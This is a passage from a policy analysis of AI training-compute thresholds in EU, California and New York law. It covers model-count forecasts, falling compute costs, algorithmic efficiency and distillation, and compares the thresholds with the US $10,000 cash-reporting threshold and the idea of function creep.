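The same amount of computing took far more hardware a few years earlier. According to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the chip before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. That is 54 to 60 million chip-hours for roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or about 27 million chip-hours per 10^25 operations. The H100s in the example need about a quarter as many.

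The saving in money is smaller, because newer chips cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 1.35-fold a year. Suppose that 10^25 operations cost $14 million in mid-2023, when models trained on H100s began to appear. The trend then gives these costs for other dates:

| | Mid-2020 | Mid-2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | $34 million | $14 million | $5 million |
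| 10^26 operations | $340 million | $140 million | $50 million |

The 2026 figures are extrapolated from the trend, not current price quotes. Epoch's range for the trend, 1.25-fold to 1.47-fold a year, would put the cost of 10^25 operations between $3.6 million and $6.4 million at the end of 2026. On the central estimate, the cost fell by about 85% in six and a half years. The $10,000 cash threshold took half a century to lose about the same share of its real value.

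These prices would also have affected which training runs California's vetoed SB 1047 covered, since the bill applied only to runs costing more than $100 million. A run of 10^26 operations would have cost over that amount in 2023 and well under it by the end of 2026.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning begin with the world's supply of computing power for AI and work down to individual models. Their method has four steps:

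1. Project the total compute available for AI, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Set aside the part that goes to training, about 40%. Developers use the rest for other things, mainly running finished models for users (inference).
3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes.
4. Count the models above each threshold.

An invented example shows how the last two steps produce growth. Suppose developers use 10^27 operations for training in one year. They put 60% into two models of 3 × 10^26 each, 30% into ten models of 3 × 10^25 each, and the rest into small models. Twelve models are above 10^25 and two are above 10^26. The next year they have four times as much compute and divide it the same way. The ten medium-sized models now take 1.2 × 10^26 operations each, so twelve models are above 10^26 instead of two.

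Kumar and Manning give these cumulative totals:

| Threshold | End of 2026, median | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |

Each year adds more models than the one before. The medians imply an average of 44 new models a year above 10^25 in 2027 and 2028. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports about two a month during 2024. (Kumar and Manning also forecast thresholds that move with the largest training run, and those cover a much steadier number of models.)

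Raising the threshold by a given factor would remove a smaller share of AI models than of cash reports. Doubling the $10,000 threshold would remove 65% of cash reports. In this forecast, multiplying the compute threshold by ten would remove 69% of models at the end of 2026 and 51% at the end of 2028. The exponent a, which describes how quickly cases become rarer as they get larger, is about 0.5 for models in 2026 and 0.3 in 2028, compared with 1.5 for cash. The comparison is rough because the model counts are cumulative, while cash reports are counted annually.

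The assumed growth rate of total compute matters a great deal. Growth of 4.1-fold a year would multiply the supply by about 280 in four years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of global AI computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would multiply the supply by about 120 over the same period. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total supply grew at that rate, it would increase about 39-fold in four years.

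The largest developers are expanding faster. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to the same Epoch series. A growth rate of 4.1 therefore looks too high for the world, but less so for the companies that train the largest models. Those companies are only part of the market, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

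The 40% share for training is also uncertain. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute for inference, which leaves 56% for training and experiments. If 40% goes to training, only 16% remains for experiments. Companies run many experiments before they commit to a large training run, and the compute spent on them doesn't add a released model to the count.

### Epoch AI's projection

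In May 2025, Epoch made a separate projection. It first estimated the computing power used in the largest training run by multiplying expected spending on the largest computing cluster by the computing power each dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then used the pattern of model sizes since 2010 to estimate how far below the largest run other models would fall, and drew a growing number of models from that pattern each year.

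In the median scenario, about 10 models are above 10^26 at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027, 80 at the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 count is 61 if investment stalls and only one or two developers keep up, and 528 if investment booms and spreads across many companies. A threshold of 10^27 delays the growth by only about a year at first, and more than 100 models are above it by 2030.

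The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, with medians of 24 and about 30 models above 10^26. After that Epoch expects faster growth, reaching 80 models about a year earlier than Kumar and Manning expect. Epoch's projection is higher even though it counts only "notable" models, such as those that set a record on a benchmark, attract many citations or have many users. This restriction makes little difference near the frontier, where almost every model is notable, but it excludes many smaller ones. When Epoch made the projection, it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations, and only 156 of them were notable.

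Some of the projection's inputs rest on judgment. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for forecasts to check the scenarios, and it cut the median scenario's largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion because the original figure implied more electricity than seemed plausible. In Epoch's tests of the projection, the total number of models and the spread of their sizes consistently affected the results more than investment did, while hardware efficiency and the length of training runs hardly mattered.

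One of those inputs, the number of new models, has already departed from the trend. In Epoch's median scenario, the annual number of notable models with known compute grows by 18% a year. Stanford HAI, using Epoch's database, counts 119 notable models of all kinds in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. The decline may be partly a delay in recording, since Epoch keeps adding older models and small ones often qualify only after they have gathered citations or users. But if the number of new models stays flat, the median projection is too high.

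### How many models Epoch has counted

The best evidence that a fixed threshold covers more models over time comes from a lower threshold, 10^23 training operations. According to Epoch AI, only two models exceeded it in 2020, while developers released over 40 such models in 2023 alone. By 2025 the total was at least 324.

The record for 10^25 is shorter because the first model at that scale, GPT-4, came out in March 2023. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still referred to "a few models" above 10^25 and none above 10^26. The list of 33 followed in mid-2025, but more than a dozen of those models had already come out by October 2024. Some of the apparent growth therefore came from Epoch's later research rather than new models.

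Epoch estimated the compute for nearly all of the 33 entries. It took one figure, for Inflection-2, from the developer's announcement. Where it could, it calculated the others from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Otherwise it compared the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knew. When Epoch tested this comparison method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

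Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure. Epoch included OpenAI's o3, for example, because it probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and because OpenAI had enough chips. Another six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so they could be below the threshold if those estimates are slightly too high. Epoch also named 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 but might be above it.

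Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer total, and its data on recent models have large gaps. A 2026 Epoch table puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25. Both estimates are labeled speculative, which in Epoch's database means the true figure could be up to 30 times larger or smaller, so GPT-5 could be below 10^25 or above 10^27. The table gives no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, or for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, from 2026. The best-documented recent models are Chinese ones with downloadable weights, and some are below the European threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is just under it at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24.

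These data aren't enough to tell whether the forecasts are right. If developers had kept adding two models a month above 10^25, the list of 33 would reach about 69 by the end of 2026, not far from Kumar and Manning's 77. Epoch had projected about ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, but only three known models have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, which were on the mid-2025 list, and Grok 4. Others may exist without any public estimate of their compute, or developers may have trained fewer very large models than Epoch expected.

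There is some evidence that growth in the largest training runs slowed, at least in 2025. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's analysis as reported by Transformer. OpenAI was short of chips, and extra training in reasoning gave comparable improvements for much less compute. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 operations until 2027. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, although it estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

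Even with these gaps, the training compute of the largest models has clearly risen further above the thresholds. The European threshold of 10^25 was about half of GPT-4's training compute in 2023 and is about 2% of Grok 4's.

### Cheaper compute and bigger budgets

Training runs grow because each dollar buys more computing and because developers spend more dollars. Kumar and Manning draw on one estimate that multiplies three yearly growth factors:

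1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5 ≈ 3.3

(The usual rounded figure is 3.4.) More efficient chips account for the 1.35, growth in chip production for the 1.65, and the leading companies' growing share of the chips for the 1.5. Since the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

log 1.35 ÷ log 3.4 ≈ 0.25

Chip efficiency therefore contributes about a quarter of the growth.

That may slightly overstate how much cheaper computing has become, because a more efficient chip can also cost more. Epoch AI's projection uses the computing power each dollar buys, which grows about 1.3-fold a year. Spending on the largest cluster grows about threefold a year, and training runs get about 13% longer. Together, these make training compute grow about 4.4-fold a year, with cheaper computing contributing less than a fifth of that growth. Epoch also attributes most of the growth in training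 compute since 2010 to higher spending.

The threshold would cover more new models each year even if training budgets stopped growing, as long as computing power per dollar kept improving. At 1.35-fold improvement a year, every training run would grow by that factor. With an exponent of 0.5, the annual number of new models above the threshold would then rise by about 16% a year and double in under five years.

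Bigger budgets mostly add models above the threshold from companies that can already afford very large training runs, the ones lawmakers had in mind, while cheaper computing brings in smaller companies. On the trend above, a company could train a model using 10^25 operations for $5 million in computing at the end of 2026, compared with $34 million in 2020.

### Models above the threshold and companies with duties

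The number of models above 10^25 can differ from the number that European law regulates. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Four of the models on Epoch's list come from Chinese developers and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Whether the Act covers them depends on whether those companies offer them in Europe. Another entry, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch listed it.

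Three of the 33 models, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. High compute alone doesn't make a model general-purpose, so someone also has to decide whether a video generator can do a wide enough range of tasks. If a model qualifies, its provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, which would be a better guide to the law's coverage than any outside estimate.

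A regulator that treated every substantial modification as a new model would get a much higher count than Epoch. Epoch's projection includes only models that involve a new training run above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch's list of 33 likewise doesn't count the many modified versions of Llama 3.1 405B separately, but it gives o1 and o3 their own entries, although Epoch thinks they probably build on an existing model. In California and New York, compute from later training also counts toward the 10^26 threshold.

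Other differences raise or lower the legal count. Epoch can include only publicly known models, while California's basic duties apply to anyone who trains a model above the threshold, even if only the developer's own staff use it. The forecasts are running totals, so they still include models that developers have since withdrawn.

The 33 models on Epoch's list come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. The three models with estimates above 10^26 come from xAI and Anthropic, though OpenAI and Google have probably crossed that threshold too with models whose compute they haven't disclosed.

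The number of companies matters more in California and New York because, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, both states place their duties only on developers. A large developer that releases a fifth frontier model in California has to publish another transparency report, but it can keep using the same risk framework. A company crossing 10^26 for the first time has to set up incident reporting, and also a risk framework if its revenue is above $500 million. If most of the 81 models that Kumar and Manning expect by the end of 2028 come from the same few companies, the states will have many more documents to read but few new developers to supervise. Epoch AI left a forecast of the number of developers for future work.

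## Does a fixed amount of training compute keep marking the same danger?

A training run of 10^25 operations produces a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding better ways to train. Models as capable as those a fixed compute threshold first covered can therefore now stay below it. At the same time, more models cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. Whether this wider coverage is a fault depends on whether lawmakers want the threshold to mark a level of danger or the leading edge of the technology. European law defines its target as the leading edge but uses a fixed threshold to identify it.

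### What 10^25 operations buys

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. It rises when researchers improve a model's design, training method or data. They usually measure this improvement by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took C operations takes C ÷ r^t operations after t years.

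Suppose r is 3, and take whatever capability 10^25 operations bought at the start. Three years later, the same capability takes

10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 operations

A developer who still uses 10^25 operations gets a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 at the start. To keep covering models as capable as those that first took 10^25 operations, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23.

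The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the number of operations it needs, because each operation also gets cheaper. If the operations needed fall threefold each year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as many, a capability that cost $14 million in computing in mid-2023 would have cost about $210,000 in mid-2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example in chips. At threefold a year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The paper concludes that monitoring must cover smaller amounts of computing to detect the same capability.

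### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first long training run. Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It measured how much capability rises with compute among models that share a training recipe, and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, which also counts the training after pre-training.

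*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simpler method. It tracked the smallest amount of compute that any model had so far used to reach each benchmark score. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results, and the author expected it to fall about 20-fold the following year.

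The newest figure, about 2.5-fold, is much lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools three estimates of training efficiency with one for the efficiency of running finished models. Tadepalli focuses mainly on running models, so the result is only a rough guide to training compute.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Needed after three years, starting from 10^25 |
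|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1 × 10^21 |

The ranges matter more than the central figures. If the compute requirement halves each year, it is still above 10^24 after three years. If it falls 50-fold each year, it drops to 8 × 10^19, which a single modern chip could perform in under three days. It is hard to believe that any capability worth regulating would need so little compute, so the highest rates probably don't last.

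The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, which is how soon others can reach a capability with less compute once someone has reached it. That is the relevant measure for a legal threshold. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs.

Catch-up is also hard to measure. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that the results for individual scores ranged from almost no improvement to more than 19,000-fold a year. The commenter also suspected that newer models do better on benchmarks partly because developers train for those tests. The author accepted that the exact number was unreliable, but both still thought threefold a year was too low for catch-up.

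Some evidence points the other way. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations may account for most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, and their benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, as Epoch AI summarizes them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, better methods help developers with small budgets less than the averages suggest, and equally capable models fall below the threshold more slowly. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

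### Copying, reusing and thinking for longer

A developer can also save training compute by reusing an existing model. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing models can reduce training compute by up to about tenfold. With a tenfold reduction, a model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train would take 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold.

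Distillation needs a teacher model, so it mainly helps developers who are following someone else. The first company to reach a new capability still has to train at full scale and will probably cross the threshold, but the companies that copy it may not. The European count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Pistillo and Villalobos find it unclear whether it also includes the compute used to train a teacher model that is itself below the threshold.

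Developers with few chips have a strong reason to economize. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Anthropic has accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports a different explanation from Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, which could also be true: a shortage of compute forced the company to work on research and efficiency.

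Training after the first long run also adds capability with relatively little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times the original compute, while fine-tuning at the time added only about 1% to the total. The gap has narrowed somewhat since 2024 because companies now put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

A developer can improve a model's answers without further training by having it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. This takes more inference compute, the computing needed to run a model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore match one trained with 10^27. None of the thresholds Ansari surveyed accounts for inference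 compute.

Extra inference adds to the cost of every answer, though. If an answer normally costs a cent, 1,000 times as much inference raises that to $10. A business that needs a million answers would do better to pay for more training, but a person who wants help with one attack needs far fewer. Heavy inference therefore weakens the threshold most for rare, serious misuse, which the laws are partly meant to prevent. Heavy inference is also getting cheaper. Tadepalli takes one estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers efficiency from the prices of models that anyone can download and host. By that estimate, which excludes the effect of better chips, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year.

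### Is the hundredth dangerous model as dangerous as the first?

Suppose a model can guide a moderately skilled person through making a dangerous pathogen. On the absolute view of risk, the hundredth such model matters as much as the first, because it gives its users the same help and adds another set of safeguards that might fail. On this view, the threshold is still working as it should if the number of models above 10^25 rises to about 165 by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast.

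The hundredth model to cross the threshold adds little danger if an attacker can already download the first. It can add more if the first 99 are behind safeguards and the hundredth isn't, because an attacker will look for the least protected model.

On the relative view, the danger lies at or beyond the frontier, where nobody yet knows what a model can do and society has had no time to prepare. As people gain experience with a level of capability, software companies fix the flaws that models have learned to find, and schools and banks get used to realistic fakes. Regulators can then watch that level less closely, and the rule should stop covering it. Heim and Koessler include society's ability to deal with attacks among the factors that should affect where the threshold is set.

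The disagreement depends largely on whether society adapts to a capability before it reaches careless or hostile people. There may not be much time to adapt, since the commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that Moonshot's downloadable model was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably about six. The time needed also depends on the threat. A company can patch a software flaw within weeks, but protecting a population against a new pathogen takes far longer, so the relative view is more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons.

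Work by Ho and colleagues gives a sense of how the two views come apart. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 a year, of which better methods would supply about 0.3 even if compute stayed the same. A new model trained with exactly 10^25 operations therefore becomes more capable every year and still falls about 0.25 further behind the best. Over three years it gains 0.9, roughly the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while its gap to the frontier widens by 0.75. (The figure of 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.)

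Someone who holds the absolute view should conclude from this that 10^25 is becoming too high, and someone who holds the relative view that it is becoming too low, so neither has much reason to leave it unchanged. Supporters of the absolute view don't always mention that a threshold low enough to keep covering models as capable as GPT-4 would cover hundreds of models, many from small developers.

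The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 came close to adopting the absolute view. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it extended to any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, the draft would have covered models trained with less and less compute. The version the governor vetoed no longer included this test.

### The European definition

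The AI Act's definition supports the relative view. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it in 2023 may not meet it now. On this reading, the presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations have high-impact capabilities becomes less accurate each year for models just above that threshold. Providers should therefore find the presumption easier to contest over time.

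Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the definition is a mistake because it counts large-scale manipulation or discrimination as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, even though lesser ones can cause the same harm. They also expect a compute threshold to miss small models that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and to catch large models that hardly anyone relies on.

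Other parts of the Act fit the absolute view better. Recital 110 lists risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mentions lower barriers to developing them. A model can lower those barriers by the same amount whether it is the best in the world or the fiftieth best.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold in response to technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, but doesn't specify whether it should rise or fall. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed capability, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to catch only the most advanced models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. In early 2025, the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained with much less compute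 than its American rivals, led European policymakers to consider a change, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The threshold was still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026.

### Capable models below the threshold, dated ones above it

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses data from an index that averages ten benchmarks. GPT-4, which is above the European threshold, scores between 20 and 25 on this index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scores 65.9. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth as many as GPT-4 and well below the threshold. Grok 3, which xAI released seven months before DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and probably trained with more than 10^26 operations, scores between 45 and 50.

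This is awkward for a fixed threshold whether it is meant to cover every model at or above a certain capability or only those at the frontier. The European rule covers GPT-4, which is years out of date, but misses a far stronger model. The comparison is imperfect because some of the older scores are estimates, newer models tend to use more compute for each answer, and general benchmarks don't measure how much a model would help an attacker.

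The higher threshold of 10^26 in California and New York may already miss models at the frontier. GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, was below it if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is right. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The drop in compute may have been temporary. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-6 probably would not.

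Specialized models pose a different problem because they may never need much compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3, which designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps toward a biological attack easier. The paper attributes 1.07 × 10^24 operations of training compute to the smallest version, which anyone can download. That attribution looks wrong, because by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per word-like unit of data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion units would have taken about 6.5 × 10^21. The larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version's training compute is less than a thousandth of the European threshold.

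A lower threshold wouldn't cover ESM3, because the Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. Researchers also disagree about whether such tools add much to the real danger. Qureshi and colleagues cite others who doubt it, and their own ratings of the seven steps are subjective.

### Compute as a first filter

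Heim and Koessler accept most of these problems and expect better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. They defend the threshold only as a first filter, followed by a closer look at the model. It should alert regulators and make companies that cross it put enough resources into understanding the risks. A company that takes precautions because of the compute figure alone should be able to drop them once they prove unnecessary.

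With a filter of this kind, false alarms are easier to tolerate than misses. Someone examines a harmless model that crosses the threshold and finds little to worry about, but a dangerous model that stays below may never be examined. The Commission can designate such a model, but it first has to learn that the model exists and why it matters. This favors a low threshold with light duties. The European duties go well beyond a simple notice, so each false alarm imposes a greater burden.

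Heim and Koessler leave open whether the threshold should move up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it would be evidence that the models it covers pose little risk and the growing number of smaller companies that have to comply. They also suggest adding other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users, as compute becomes a worse guide to risk.

The filter works best for the first model to reach a new level of capability, because that model usually takes a very large training run and its developer can't distill from a better one. It works worst for the models that follow a year or two later, which may be just as capable and have less careful developers. Heim and Koessler's defense is therefore stronger on the relative view of risk than on the absolute one.

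### Why cash is different

Inflation changes what $10,000 buys, but nothing reduces the number of dollars a criminal has to launder. A drug seller with $50,000 in cash has $50,000 to deposit, however skilled the launderer. As prices rise, the same quantity of drugs brings in more dollars, so the proceeds are more likely to exceed the threshold. The coverage of the $10,000 threshold therefore only grows over time.

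In cash reporting, the nearest equivalent to training below the threshold is splitting a deposit. Splitting leaves the total unchanged, so a bank can still find it by adding up the day's transactions. A developer with a more efficient method never performs the extra operations, so a regulator has nothing further to count. Distillation is a closer match, because someone performed the operations that trained the teacher model and a regulator could in principle count them. The motives also differ, since people split deposits to avoid a report, while developers look for efficient methods mainly because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler distinguish this kind of progress from active circumvention.

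An unchanged threshold also adds different kinds of cases in the two systems. Inflation adds reports of cash sums that are smaller in real terms than any the Treasury asked for in 1972. A model trained with ordinary methods that only just crosses 10^25 today is more capable than one that only just crossed it in 2023. Raising the cash threshold in line with prices would remove the smallest transactions, while raising a compute threshold in line with the largest training runs would exempt models more capable than those the law was written to catch.

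## Is wider coverage without a new decision a form of function creep?

Wider coverage under an unchanged threshold is more clearly policy drift than function creep. Inflation has brought many more people into the cash-reporting system without changing the system's purpose or what each report records. The argument for function creep is still serious, because the $10,000 threshold also limited how much the government could learn about people's banking. Two Supreme Court justices relied on that limit when the Court upheld the reporting requirement in 1974. Compute thresholds raise the same issue with less at stake, since AI developers report on themselves.

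### Function creep, drift and conversion

Function creep is, loosely, the gradual growth of a monitoring system beyond the purpose people set it up for and accepted. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) was the first to analyze it in depth. It defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" (what the system is supposed to do) that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. To qualify, a change has to be hard to notice while it happens, and it has to alter the kind of thing the system does, not just how much it does.

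The term is also a criticism. Koops observes that "creep" suggests slowness and stealth, though writers who use it rarely explain what is wrong with the change. On Koops's account, people who call a change function creep claim that an apparent change in degree is really a change in kind, and ask for a debate about it.

*Function creep and privacy*, from the research center of the Dutch justice ministry, defines function creep more narrowly, as adding a new function to a system meant for another purpose or linking data collected for one function to a system that serves another. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a company that uses a system to control who can enter its grounds and later uses it to track attendance.

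If that company hired another thousand people, its gates would record more entries, but nobody would call this function creep. Suppose instead that the gates record only people who leave after 8 p.m., so that guards can check on anyone who had no reason to be there. Working hours shift until most of the staff leave after eight. The list of unusual visits has become an attendance record, though nobody has changed a setting. Koops's definition could cover this, but the Dutch description would cover it only once a manager used the list to check attendance.

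Political scientists have separate names for the two kinds of change. In *Drift and conversion*, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) describe drift as happening when policies are "deliberately held in place" while changing circumstances alter their effects. Their example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. Conversion happens when people redirect a policy toward a purpose its makers did not intend. For example, Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but corporations persuaded federal courts to apply it to labor unions.

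Inflation lowers the real value of both the $10,000 threshold and a fixed minimum wage, but it makes banks report more while protecting workers less. In both cases, people who like the effect only have to prevent an update.

### Purpose, uses, people and data

A monitoring system has a purpose, a set of uses, a group of people it covers and a set of facts it records about them. Inflation has directly changed only the group of people covered.

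The Bank Secrecy Act's original purpose was to produce records and reports useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. Congress widened that purpose in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. FinCEN may now also require reports that are useful in intelligence work against international terrorism, according to a joint proposal by the Federal Reserve Board and FinCEN in the Federal Register (2020).

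The uses of the reports have changed even more. In the early 1970s, banks sent their cash reports to the Internal Revenue Service. Another federal agency could get information from a report only if its head asked in writing, specifying the information, the investigation it was for, and why it was needed. Agencies with access, including state and local police, now search the report database themselves.

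The data collected on each person have changed less. The 1974 form already collected the name, address, occupation and social security number of the person making the transaction, similar details about anyone that person was acting for, and the amount and denominations of the cash. FinCEN has since added fields, again by explicit decision.

| Part of the cash-reporting system | Effect of leaving the threshold at $10,000 | Explicit changes |
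|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None | Congress added intelligence work against terrorism |
| Uses | None directly | Agencies gained the power to search a shared database |
| People covered | More people, with smaller sums in real terms | Casinos and other businesses now file reports too |
| Data on each person | None | FinCEN lengthened the form |

If function creep requires a change in purpose or use, the searchable database is a better example of it than the threshold. In 1974 an investigator had to know what to ask for, but today an investigator can enter a name and find out whether any reports mention it.

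### What the Supreme Court accepted in 1974

In June 1972, a group of bank customers, a bank, the California Bankers Association and the American Civil Liberties Union sued to stop the Treasury from enforcing the Bank Secrecy Act. A three-judge federal court in California upheld most of the Act but struck down its provisions on reporting domestic transactions. The court objected that the Act let the Treasury demand reports on virtually every domestic transaction, including personal checks.

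The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling 6–3 in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, judged the rules the Treasury had issued rather than everything the Act would allow. The Act imposed no penalties by itself, so its effect depended on the regulations, which required reports only for cash transactions over $10,000.

The $10,000 threshold also kept the customers from challenging the domestic reports. None had shown that they made cash transactions that large, and the Court refused to assume that someone with a bank account would. They therefore lacked standing, the personal stake a person needs to sue. The Court added that it was not suggesting that a customer with standing would win.

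Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but wrote a separate concurrence, which Justice Harry Blackmun joined. Powell accepted the reports because the regulations had narrowed the Act. He wrote that "a significant extension" of the reporting requirements would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions" for him. He noted that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that agencies could see the reports without going to a judge. If Powell and Blackmun had sided with the three dissenters, the Court would have ruled against the reporting rules five to four.

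Powell does not mention inflation, and the threshold he approved is still $10,000. But $10,000 in 2023 was worth about $1,370 in 1972 prices. If the Treasury had announced in 1974 that it would cut the threshold to $1,370, Powell would have had difficulty calling that extension of the reporting requirement insignificant.

His reasons apply less well to inflation. He worried about what reports would reveal if the Treasury used its full authority under the Act, which could have extended to checks. A check shows whom someone paid, such as a doctor, a church or a political party, while a cash report shows that someone deposited $12,000, and often little about how they earned it or will spend it. A report on a smaller real sum intrudes on one more person, but it reveals no more than a report on a larger one.

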